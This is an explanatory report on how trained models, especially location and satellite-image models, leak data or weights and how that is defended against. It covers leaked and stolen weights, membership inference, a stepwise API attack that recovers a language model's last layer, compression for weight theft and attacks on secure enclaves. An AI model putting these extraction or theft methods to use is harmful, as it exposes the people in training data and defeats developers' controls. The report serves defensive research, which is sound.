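A privacy audit estimates how much a model would reveal to an attacker, but it doesn't measure how often outsiders obtain model weights. Only a few cases of this are public, and they involve language models and a company that hosts other firms' AI. As of December 2026, there is no public report of leaked weights from a mobility model or a model trained on restricted imagery.

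That absence is weak evidence that such models are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Breach-reporting laws mostly cover personal data, and a company may decide that model weights do not count. An intelligence agency would probably not announce the leak of an image classifier.

### Copies that approved users passed on

In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA, including the weights, to researchers approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that a download link appeared on the forum 4chan in March. Copies then spread through torrents, which pass files directly between users' computers, so shutting down a central server could not stop them. The leak apparently came from someone with approved access, not from a break-in. Meta said it still aimed to share such models with researchers, and in July 2023 it published the weights of the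 next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan. The Decoder reported that users found it matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most of their tests. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a watermarked and quantised copy of an old model.

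A watermark is a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy to the customer who received it, but it cannot bring the copy back. Quantising, which rounds the weights to shorter numbers to make the file smaller, probably gives training data little protection. If the rounded model still predicts well, its confidence in each answer must be close to the original's, and most membership attacks use that confidence.

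Both leaks became known because someone published the files. A competitor or foreign government that obtained a location model would have good reason to keep its copy secret.

### Stolen credentials at a hosting company

The clearest recent case is Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that an intruder had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Later that month, intruders broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that on October 24 they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program.

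Fireworks' first notice, on October 9, confirmed access to customers' secrets (passwords and keys used by software) but reported no sign that model data had leaked, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's announcements. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that on November 9, Fireworks added that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. 杨 describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. A customer who relied on the October notice would have been falsely reassured about its model for a month.

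Press accounts differ over which breach exposed the models. Claims Journal attributes the exposure to the first breach, while Greig mentions datasets and other AI-related data only when describing the second. None of these accounts identifies the models, so it is unknown whether any was trained on location data or whether the intruders took complete, usable copies.

The weights may not have been the target. Fireworks linked its breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal credentials to run AI models at someone else's expense and resell the access. Google's security teams have seen such attacks run up fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. Criminals looking for something to resell could therefore obtain a customer's partly trained model by accident.

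An unfinished model can still expose the people in its training data. Training may have passed over every record several times before the theft, and an attacker can compare a copy saved partway through training with the finished version. But if the attacker also took the training dataset, the weights add little, because the attacker already has the records.

### Misuse that leaves the weights in place

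Several other incidents in 2026 are easy to mistake for weight leaks. In April, a group reportedly gained unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems. Anthropic, which was investigating, had restricted the model to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026) quotes the security executive David Lindner, who considered a leak nearly inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably had access. The report describes people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still revoke their access.

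*Distillation* also works without the weights. Someone sends a model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of doing this to American models on a large scale. The new model gains many of the original's abilities but not its weights. If someone distilled a place recommender by asking about named users, the new model would probably also learn some of those users' habits.

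Intruders broke into Hugging Face, the largest public store of AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The site is an obvious target for weight theft because it holds thousands of organisations' private models, but the disclosure does not establish that any weights leaked.

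### Where attackers have found location data

Thieves seeking location data have so far stolen the records themselves rather than models trained on them. The best-known breach, made public in January 2025, was at Gravy Analytics, a US broker that collected location data originating from ordinary phone apps. Its parent company, Unacast, told Norway's data protection authority that an intruder had entered its Amazon cloud storage with a misappropriated key. Hackers posted samples online containing tens of millions of location points. Researchers who examined them found phones at the White House, the Kremlin and military bases, and could follow some devices to their owners' homes.

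Someone who steals a file of places and times already has the records and doesn't need a membership test. Four points are usually enough to single out a person's trajectory. A recommender trained on the same data would reveal only part of it, and less reliably. Cai and colleagues' best attack on a recommender found a user's favourite place on the first guess about half the time.

The Fireworks breaches also reached Uber, a mobility company, though no one has reported a leak of its location data. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) describes the exposure of licence records and personal details of more than 149,000 people. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) gives Uber's account, in which the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read the records in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without triggering Uber's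 alerts. The same credentials could have given access to trajectories or a trained model if Uber had stored them there.

A company that guards its model's weights but leaves the trajectories in a poorly protected folder has defended the less valuable target. If it deletes the trajectories and keeps the model, the weights become the more valuable target because they are the only remaining record of what the people tracked did. Customers who were told that their data is gone may not know that this record exists.

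### What a copy adds to querying

The most obvious gain is the number of queries an attacker can make. Cai and colleagues' test for a single visit queries the model with 100 invented histories, so checking every combination of their 1,070 Foursquare users and 4,556 places would take about 487 million queries. If a service allowed ten queries a second, this would take about a year and a half, and the operator would have plenty of time to notice. On the attacker's own computers, at 10,000 queries a second, it would take less than 14 hours. These figures exclude training the shadow models, which the attacker has to do in either case.

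A leaked copy of the model returns full scores for every place, even if the public service shows only its top suggestion or rounds its probabilities. An attacker can also read some information directly from the file without running the model. Many recommenders store a row of learned numbers for each user and each place. The attacker can count the user rows to learn how many users the developer included, and two users with similar rows probably have similar habits. If the file includes the list of places, the attacker can check whether an unmarked building is on it. User rows normally have only ID numbers, so the attacker needs another file, or knowledge of someone's habits, to match them to names.

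An attacker with the weights can also calculate the gradient for a particular record. The gradient is usually small if the model has learned that record well. Researchers disagree about whether this helps the attacker much beyond what the model's confidence already reveals.

Two successive versions of a model can reveal more than either one alone. Suppose a company retrains its predictor every month. For one person's trajectory, the April version gives a small clinic a probability of 3%, and the May version gives it 15%. The rise suggests that the person's visits were added to the training data between the two versions. An attacker can use the April model as a shadow model, because it was trained on nearly the same data without the new records. The attacker would still want other models for comparison, to estimate how much the probability changes by chance in retraining.

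*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020) found that comparing snapshots of a language model from before and after an update could reveal detailed information about the data that had changed. A black-box attacker can also compare versions, but must choose the queries before the old version disappears, whereas an attacker with both sets of weights can decide years later whom to look for.

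Nobody can withdraw a stolen copy of a model, so the people in its training data are also exposed to future attacks. Of the defences covered so far, only differential privacy limits those attacks, and only for the unit it protects.

### Whether weights improve membership inference

The case against any large gain comes from Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*. They treat training as a random process that favours weights with low error on the training data. If θ stands for the weights and ℓ(θ, z) for the model's error on record z, known as its *loss*, the probability of ending up with θ is proportional to

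e^(−(ℓ(θ, z₁) + ℓ(θ, z₂) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)) / T),

where T measures how random the training is. Adding a record z to the training set adds one more term to the sum. For fixed other data, the likelihood ratio on which the best membership test relies is therefore

Pr(θ | z included) / Pr(θ | z left out) = c(z) × e^(−ℓ(θ, z) / T).

The factor c(z) reflects how hard the record is to predict and does not depend on the particular weights that training produced. The weights affect the ratio only through the loss, which a black-box attacker can calculate from the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. On these assumptions, an attacker gains nothing for a membership test by stealing the weights. The attacker still has to estimate c(z), which is the purpose of shadow models.

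In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) dispute the assumption that stochastic gradient descent produces weights with those probabilities. The formula would hold if the noise in training were equally strong in every direction, but the noise from random batches varies with direction and is usually strongest where the error rises most steeply. The probability of reaching particular weights therefore does not depend on the loss alone, so a test that uses only the loss misses some evidence. Their formula for the best test includes the record's gradient and the curvature of the error around the trained weights, which only someone with the weights can calculate.

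The attack based on that formula needs no shadow models, but it assumes that the attacker knows all the other training records, which an auditor does and a thief with only the weights does not. Calculating the curvature also takes a lot of computation for large models. The result is therefore a better reason to give auditors the weights than to expect thieves to use this attack.

The most striking experimental gain comes from an older paper, *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, in which Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2019) attacked a well-performing image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 categories. A black-box attack was right 54.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and an attack that also used gradients was right 74.3% of the time. But the attacker learned to recognise members from a sample of known training records, which an outsider may not have.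 Some of the 20-point gap may also reflect the weakness of the black-box attack, which predated the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). LiRA extracts much more from the same outputs by judging each record separately. Jebreel and Sánchez, reviewing the later evidence, conclude that white-box access gives at most a marginal advantage.

Stolen weights probably add little to membership inference against a recommender that already returns full probabilities. Developers whose service hides the probabilities should not take reassurance from this, because Sablayrolles and colleagues' argument assumes that a black-box attacker can see the loss. Customers of a trajectory generator, for example, see only finished trajectories. An attacker with a diffusion model's weights can measure how well it removes noise from a chosen trajectory, as Bouras and colleagues did, and this provides the signal that is sufficient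 according to the theory. No published study has run matched attacks on one location model with and without its weights, so the size of the gain is unknown.

### Rebuilding training data from weights

To use membership inference, an attacker must already have a record to test. An attacker with the weights could instead try to recover training records directly from them, which Rao and colleagues include among the risks to geospatial foundation models. They cite *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Vardi and colleagues, 2022), which recovered recognisable images from a classifier trained to sort 500 small pictures into two groups.

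The method relies on a mathematical result about certain networks that train until they separate the two groups perfectly. Their final weights approximately satisfy

θ = λ₁y₁∇f(θ, x₁) + λ₂y₂∇f(θ, x₂) + … + λₙyₙ∇f(θ, xₙ),

where xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its group, f is the network's output, and ∇f is how that output changes with the weights. The coefficient λᵢ is zero except for images close to the boundary between the groups. The attacker knows θ and searches for images and coefficients that make the two sides match. The images that come back are the borderline ones, which the network found hardest to classify.

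Unlike the model in the experiment, a next-place predictor predicts one of thousands of places, trains on far more examples and rarely fits them perfectly. The experiment shows that weights can contain recoverable training records, but it does not estimate the risk to a commercial location model.

Rao and colleagues do not report a real leak of model weights. Their four-page vision paper, presented at a conference on geographic information systems in November 2023, sets out risks and research directions without testing any. It covers weight theft in a single sentence. The real incidents it mentions in the same passage are leaks of payment details and chat histories from ChatGPT, which exposed users' data and not the model. The paper also proposes encrypting the weights but does not measure how well that would work on a geospatial model.

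The paper is more useful as a reminder that an attacker may not need the weights. Rao and colleagues point out that developers often connect these models to outside databases, and that an attacker might get a model to output the database's credentials or the private locations stored in it. Training with differential privacy would not prevent this, because those locations were never in the training data.

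### Weights that developers publish

Access control cannot protect a model's weights once the developer publishes them, as IBM and NASA did with their satellite model Prithvi-100M in August 2023. Its training images were public and came from the Landsat and Sentinel-2 satellites at a resolution of 30 metres. Each pixel covers an area larger than most houses, so the images cannot show individual people or cars. Choosing harmless training data protected this release more reliably than any later measure could have.

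Foundation models are meant to be adapted, and the risk changes when another organisation adapts the public model to restricted images. Anyone who then obtains the adapted weights can download the original and compare the two. The original predates the restricted training, so any differences come from the adaptation. Some developers save only these differences, in a small file called an adapter. A leak of that file is as serious as a leak of the whole model, although staff may treat it as minor because it is small and does not work alone.

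A developer who wants to publish an adapted model can leave the most sensitive sites or people out of the training data. This protects them from membership inference, but the developer has to know which they are, and a site may become sensitive only after the release. The developer can also run the adaptation with DP-SGD. If the original model was trained on public data, that training needs no noise, so the privacy guarantee has to cover only the restricted records, grouped by person or by site. If accuracy then falls too far, the remaining option is to keep the weights private and release something narrower, such as a finished land-use map, after checking what the map reveals.

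Licence terms are a poor substitute for these choices. They can forbid users from trying to identify people, but an attacker working on a private copy is unlikely to be caught. Deleting the download page later would stop further downloads from that page, but anyone who already had the file could keep using and sharing it.

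## Tests of access control, query limits and secure hardware

A developer who keeps a model's weights private still has to let people use the model. The remaining protections apply to the interface that answers queries, the servers that store the weights and the chips that run the model. Researchers have tested several of these protections, but mostly on language models, which are usually far larger than location models and produce different kinds of output.

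### Tying each query to its sender

Cai and colleagues attacked place recommenders by entering another person's user ID with an invented history. An operator can block this by taking the ID from the caller's login instead of the query, so that customers get predictions only for themselves. An attacker could still enter someone else's route under the attacker's own ID, and the parts of the model that all users share might respond to it, but probably more weakly.

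The login check would not stop an insider who holds the model, or a business with permission to query it about other people. To guard against the business, the operator could itself choose who sees each advertisement and tell the business only how many people saw it. Cai and colleagues did not test a login check, so their results don't show how much it would help.

### Returning only the top answer

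An operator can also hide the model's probabilities and return only its top prediction. Cai and colleagues' tests on recommenders showed that this does not stop an attacker from finding a person's favourite place.

Membership inference also works without confidence scores. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, measured how much they could alter an input before the model's answer changed. Records in the training data tend to need larger alterations. An attacker testing a place recommender might enter the stops a person made one morning before visiting a clinic, then change them one at a time. If the model still suggests the clinic after most of the stops have changed, the visit was probably in its training data.

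This attack did as well as attacks that used confidence scores. Choquette-Choo and colleagues concluded that hiding or blurring the scores is not enough, and that only differential privacy and strong weight penalties meaningfully reduced leakage. The finding about weight penalties may not hold for location models, since Cai and colleagues found that a weight penalty did not protect a recommender against all four of their attacks. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, independently reached a similar conclusion about hiding scores. Their attacks sometimes beat earlier ones that used scores, and got past most of the defences Li and Zhang tested.

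Hiding scores may still make an attack slower and less certain. *OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier attacks without access to scores typically needed many queries and struggled to identify many members at a low false-positive rate. Its own attack needs only one query to the target model, so operators can't count on a high number of queries to expose an attacker.

### Recovering weights through the interface

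Detailed scores can also reveal part of the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of commercial language models by querying them as a customer would.

The last layer of a language model turns a short list of *h* hidden numbers into a score for every word or word fragment (token) in its vocabulary:

z = W × g(p),

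where p is the prompt, g(p) is the list of hidden numbers, W is the last layer's table of weights and z is the list of scores. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while *h* may be only a few thousand. The attack has three steps:

1. Send more than *h* random prompts and collect the full list of scores for each.
2. Count how many of these lists are independent, meaning that no combination of the others can produce them. The count stops rising at *h*, which reveals the width of the model.
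3. Apply a standard matrix calculation to the lists. This gives W, except that an unknown *h*-by-*h* table still mixes its columns.

The commercial services did not return full lists. They gave log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but also let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. The attacker therefore adds a large bias B to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five beside the usual favourite, R. If y stands for a reported log-probability, the true difference between the scores of token i and the favourite is

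zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

The attacker repeats this for the rest of the vocabulary, four tokens at a time.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed that the widths were correct. The team, which included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, skipped the two most expensive extractions to keep those weights secure. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities would not have been enough, because another version of the attack recovered each score with about four queries using only the bias setting and the model's chosen token.

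Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer, and no immediate practical harm from losing that layer. They did not test location models, but the attack could need far fewer queries against a recommender that returns a score for every place. If the recommender's last layer has the same form and a width of 128, about 130 queries would be enough, which no reasonable rate limit would prevent. The attacker would get the numbers that describe places but not the rows that describe users. Returning only a short list of places, without scores or a bias setting, should block this version of the attack, but it does not stop membership inference.

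Customers can also imitate a model without recovering its weights. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) trained copies of commercial models that turn text into lists of numbers, and put the cost at under $300.

### Rate limits and logs

A rate limit is much better at stopping attackers from searching a whole customer base than at protecting one chosen person. The table shows the effect of a limit of 100 queries a day on Cai and colleagues' attacks, not counting the training of shadow models.

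| What the attacker wants | Queries to the service | Time at 100 queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| One person's favourite place | 50 | Half a day |
| One person's four-place route | 101 | Just over a day |
| Whether one person visited one place | 100 | One day |
| Every pairing of 1,070 users and 4,556 places | 487 million | 13,000 years |

An attacker with 1,000 accounts could finish the last search in 13 years. RAND, a US research organisation, therefore recommends in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that operators look for unusual activity across all users as well as within each account. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling all users' queries creates its own privacy risk, and that attackers have often defeated tools for detecting malicious queries.

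Query logs pose an especially serious privacy risk for a location service. Each query to a recommender may contain the places someone has just visited, so a complete log is another collection of trajectories. The operator could delete the places sooner than the account, time and number of queries, but investigators would then have less evidence of what an attacker was looking for.

### RAND's security levels

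Controls on stored weights matter more once an intruder gets past the query interface. RAND groups these controls into five levels by the attackers they are meant to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Restricted access to the weights and a record of who used them |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, strong encryption, hardware login keys |
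| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, several people's approval for each full copy, limits on output |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Separate servers, output limits built into the hardware, confidential computing |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network that lets out at most 50 GB a month |

RAND based the levels on published sources and interviews with about 30 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. The levels are judgements of what should work, not the results of attacks on systems that met each standard. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the highest. Some thought level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND considered level 5 unattainable in 2024.

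In a later document, RAND extended this scheme from weights to the know-how behind AI models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the scheme's top level into a preliminary draft of detailed requirements, with contributions from AI companies and security specialists. Both the original scheme and the draft standard focus on the most advanced AI models, not the much smaller models that predict where people will go.

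### Controls on stored weights

*Least privilege* means giving people only the access that their work requires. Under RAND's level 3, no more than 20 people could copy the weights. Other researchers could run the model through an approved program but not read the weights file. Limiting access should be easier for a small location company than for a large AI laboratory, because fewer people at the company have a reason to handle the weights.

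If two or more people must approve access, one dishonest employee or one stolen password is not enough to copy a model. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its weights, as one of more than 100 security controls. This is the company's own account, and the announcement gives no results from an outside test.

Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk or backup, but not from an intruder who takes over an account that can decrypt them. On an ordinary server, the weights are also unencrypted in memory while the model runs. None of these controls would have prevented the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu, because the people who leaked them apparently had legitimate copies.

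An operator can test these controls before an attack. At level 3, RAND recommends hiring an expert outside team and giving it employee credentials, the system's design and its code. At level 4, it recommends running a program inside the protected servers that repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact the internet, while staff look for other ways to get data out. Whatever kind of model it uses, a mobility company could run the same exercise with a harmless file of the same size to see whether a copy could leave the server.

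### Why output limits do little for small models

Limits on outgoing data slow theft enough for someone to notice. The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the permitted speed. At 1 megabyte per second, a 1-terabyte language model takes about 11.6 days to copy, while a hypothetical 1.2-gigabyte mobility model takes 20 minutes.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 TB language model | 1.2 GB mobility model |
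|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 20 minutes |
| 50 GB per month (RAND level 5) | 20 months | 41 copies in the first month |
| 1 GB per month for each researcher (RAND level 3) | 83 years | 5 weeks |
| 400 KB per hour for a server (RAND level 3) | 285 years | 125 days |

The most sensitive part of a model may be even smaller. If a recommender stores 128 numbers for each of the 1,070 users and 4,556 places in Cai and colleagues' Foursquare data, those numbers take up about 3 megabytes. A thief could copy them in three seconds at the first limit and in about seven hours at the last.

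RAND warns that limiting output may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous to lose. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a model is much larger than the answers it needs to send out, and they require other controls when it isn't. Anthropic's "preliminary" limits on outgoing data also rely on its models being large. Even for large models, RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits work and whether legitimate users could tolerate them.

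Thieves can also shrink a model before copying it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026) compressed a small language model to about 1.15 bits per weight, roughly a fourteenth of the usual 16 bits. After further training to repair the damage, the model scored 1.6% lower on a general knowledge test. With that much compression, copying the terabyte model at 1 megabyte per second would take about 20 hours instead of 11.6 days. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models could shrink by a factor of 100 or more, but they base this partly on how close the compressed weights stayed to the originals, which is weaker evidence than testing the repaired models.

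The tests measured whether the stolen model would still be useful, but not whether it would still reveal its training data. Heavy compression followed by training on other text might erase some of what a model has memorised about individuals. A thief who wants a mobility model for its training data has little reason to compress the model and risk that loss, because the uncompressed version is already quick to copy.

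Brown and colleagues favoured hidden watermarks in the weights over the other defences they studied. These watermarks take few resources and are fairly robust, but they do not protect the people in the training data.

### Checking answers for hidden data

RAND suggests limiting a model's output in proportion to its size, for example to less than 1% of that size per year. For the 1.2-gigabyte model, the limit would be 12 megabytes a year. A list of ten places chosen from 4,556 carries at most about 15 bytes of information, so the service could send about 2,200 lists a day within that limit. This might be enough for a research group but not for a popular app.

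A busier service could instead restrict the form of its answers. If the server can send out only lists of ten place numbers, an intruder who replaced every genuine answer with pieces of the weights would need about 80 million answers to extract the whole model. At a million answers a day, that would take 80 days, and customers would soon notice that the recommendations made no sense.

A careful intruder would therefore change only a few answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect this. A separate, trusted server repeats the model's calculation with the same random seed and checks whether the answer could have come from the genuine model. Language models choose words partly at random, and different computers round numbers slightly differently, so the check has to allow for small discrepancies.

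On a language model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the data an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the amount possible without it. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, with the check, stealing a terabyte model from a service with about a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. One team member works at Anthropic, but the tests used openly available models and the team has published its code.

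The same percentage would not protect a small model on a service with that much traffic, because 0.5% of a terabyte is 5 gigabytes, enough for four copies of the mobility model every day. It would protect the model much better if the service sent only short lists of places. A recommender without random choices should be easier to check, because the second server can calculate exactly which list to expect, apart from places with almost equal scores. Rinberg and colleagues tested only language models, so a location developer would have to measure how well the method works on a recommender. The method does not stop an intruder who gets the weights out of the server by another route.

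### Confidential computing and remote attestation

The operator of a cloud server can normally read whatever is in its memory, including the weights of a running model. *Confidential computing* encrypts that memory with keys held inside the processor, so neither the operator's software nor other customers can read it. The protected area is called an *enclave* or a trusted execution environment.

The owner also needs to know that a distant server really is running in this protected mode. *Remote attestation* provides the evidence, and works roughly as follows:

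1. The server starts the enclave, and the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded into it.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret attestation key. A chain of certificates links that key to the chip's manufacturer. If the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), that chip provides a signed report too.
3. The model's owner checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
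4. If everything matches, the owner sends the key that decrypts the weights through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. The approved software decrypts the weights inside the enclave, runs the model and sends out only its answers.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly regarded confidential computing as an important next step for protecting weights, although in 2024 RAND considered the GPU versions too immature for regular use. It can also hide a user's recent positions from the cloud operator, since they enter the same protected memory as the weights. It does not stop membership inference or route extraction, because those attacks use the model's answers, which leave the enclave. A programming error in the approved software could also leak the weights even though the software's fingerprint still matched.

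### How much confidential computing slows a model

Measured slowdowns are mostly small when the system is well configured.

| Test | Hardware and task | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | Nvidia H100, running language models | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Nvidia B200, running language models, well configured | About 1–3% |
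| The same tests | Nvidia B200, running language models, badly configured | 30–40% |
| The same tests | Eight B200s, training language models | 10–13% |

ETH Zurich, a public university, led the study by Chrapek and colleagues. Asad and Grunseid work at the company Confidential.ai, so their low figures deserve some caution, but they explain their method in detail and compare the same machine with the protection on and off. They did not test whether the protection works. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that adding its attestation system to a confidential server did not slow the server further.

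These percentages may not apply to a small location model. Asad and Grunseid found that much of the overhead is a fixed delay of about 12 microseconds each time the main processor sends the GPU a task. A large language model does so much work per task that this delay can be negligible. If a small recommender sends 50 tasks per query and normally takes 0.6 milliseconds, the delays would double its time to 1.2 milliseconds. No user would notice, but the server could handle only half as many queries. Grouping queries or tasks would reduce the delay per query. A small model may not need a GPU, and Chrapek and colleagues found that enclaves on ordinary processors can be cheaper or more secure than those on GPUs.

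### Attacks on enclaves

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the main enclave systems for servers with Intel and AMD processors. According to The Hacker News (2025), the team connected a device costing less than $1,000 to a server and observed the encrypted traffic between its processor and memory. They recovered secret keys from this traffic, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy.

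Stealing an attestation key is more dangerous than reading a server's memory once. Someone who has the key can sign a false report that a model on an ordinary computer is running in an enclave. An owner who trusts the report will send the key that decrypts the weights. The team also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection, which relies partly on the enclave in the main processor.

The attack needs physical access to a server, so an intruder could not carry it out over the internet. A cloud provider's technician or a government that seized the machine might be able to. Attackers might also use their own server if the model's owner accepts reports from any genuine chip without checking which machine it belongs to and where that machine is.

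The chip makers did not dispute that the attack works. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD confirms that the attack exposed encrypted data and says it plans no fix because its enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks. The notice is dated October 28, 2025, and lists no later revision. SC Media reported that Intel did not plan a fix either. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still listed the exclusion of physical attacks as one of the gaps in commercial AI chips.

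RAND's security level 4 calls for enclaves that resist physical attacks, and RAND noted in 2024 that GPU enclaves did not. A developer who rents confidential GPUs may therefore fail to reach level 4 even after meeting every other requirement.

Some attacks on enclaves do not need a device inside the server. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack that defeated part of AMD's protection, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted data. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with updates. An owner should therefore check that the attestation report shows current software, although TEE.fail worked even on machines that passed this check.

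These attacks target the processor and its memory, so they threaten a location model as much as a language model. Confidential computing remains useful against other customers on the same server and against intruders who break into the operator's software. The owner of a model trained on restricted imagery may have to worry about a foreign state getting into the building, and so also needs guarded premises and a list of the exact machines allowed to receive the decryption key. Thiergart and colleagues add that buyers should test a sample of chips before accepting them, to confirm that the server's own software cannot read the protected memory and that the chips will not run unsigned code.

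## What agencies, regulators and data holders check in practice

Most people whose location data trains a model, and most of its buyers, will never be able to test it, so they depend on checks by someone with authority over the developer or the data. Intelligence agencies, privacy regulators and data holders all make such checks, but they look for different things, and very few have published the result of an attack.

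### Accreditation of satellite image models

The official approval scheme closest to this subject is a pilot that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) began in September 2024, called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models. According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates how a program develops and tests its model, and how robust those methods are. The scheme is meant to give every developer of such models the same standard.

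Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led NGA at the time, explained the pilot's purpose mainly in terms of accuracy. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* quotes his concern that a wrong identification could force the United States or an alliance to apologise. When NGA appointed a chief AI officer, it described the pilot's aims as reliability, safety and trustworthiness.

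SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a wider campaign that the agency had launched by May 2026. Companies can submit computer vision models to a 90-day process that validates them for national security work. Accreditation could help a company win government contracts, because officials would regard its model as vetted for operational use.

None of these public descriptions mentions membership inference, memorisation or leaked weights. The full criteria may still cover them, since much of NGA's AI work is classified and its staff published research on membership inference in 2020. But a buyer who knows only that a model is accredited has no evidence about what it reveals of its training images.

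Leakage matters more as accredited models spread. NGA has made sure its models can run on other organisations' machine learning platforms, which helps users, but each new platform may hold another copy of the weights.

NGA's reviewers could add a leakage test to the existing process. Before training, a company would hold back a random sample of its images, including all images of some sites. The reviewers could then compare how the model behaves on the training images and on the held-back ones. Holding back whole sites would let them test whether the model reveals that a place was in the training data, as well as whether it reveals that a single image was. The published experiments on aerial images did not test for whole sites.

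### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would use a copy of a company's model and take place in a data centre accredited for secret work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials would first try the idea on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

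Companies' models already ran on classified networks, but they only read secret documents to answer questions, whereas training would put the secrets into the weights. The trial on unclassified data is meant to test the models' performance, and the summary does not indicate that it would measure how much they reveal.

An accredited data centre can make the weights harder to steal, but it does not control what authorised users can learn from the model. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole Defense Department used one model, staff could receive information they were not cleared to see (Engadget, *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*).

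Intelligence agencies limit the exposure of secrets by dividing them into compartments, open only to people who need to know. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst quoted in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), says a model trained on everything would undo this. An analyst who works on Iraq has no reason to read reports from secret sources in China, but could ask the model for those sources' real names.

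Training a separate model for each compartment would keep the secrets apart, but many analysts need several compartments at once. With ten compartments there are 1,023 possible combinations of access, and each would need its own model for answers to draw on everything its users may see. Differential privacy would not easily solve this either, because a model that learned almost nothing from the reports about a secret would be of little use to the analysts cleared to read them.

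The established alternative is *retrieval-augmented generation*. The secret documents stay in a library outside the model. When an analyst asks a question, the system searches only the parts of the library open to that analyst and gives the model the relevant passages to answer from. The system can then erase the exchange. If an Iraq analyst asked about China, the search would find nothing, and the model could not recall the secret documents because it never trained on them.

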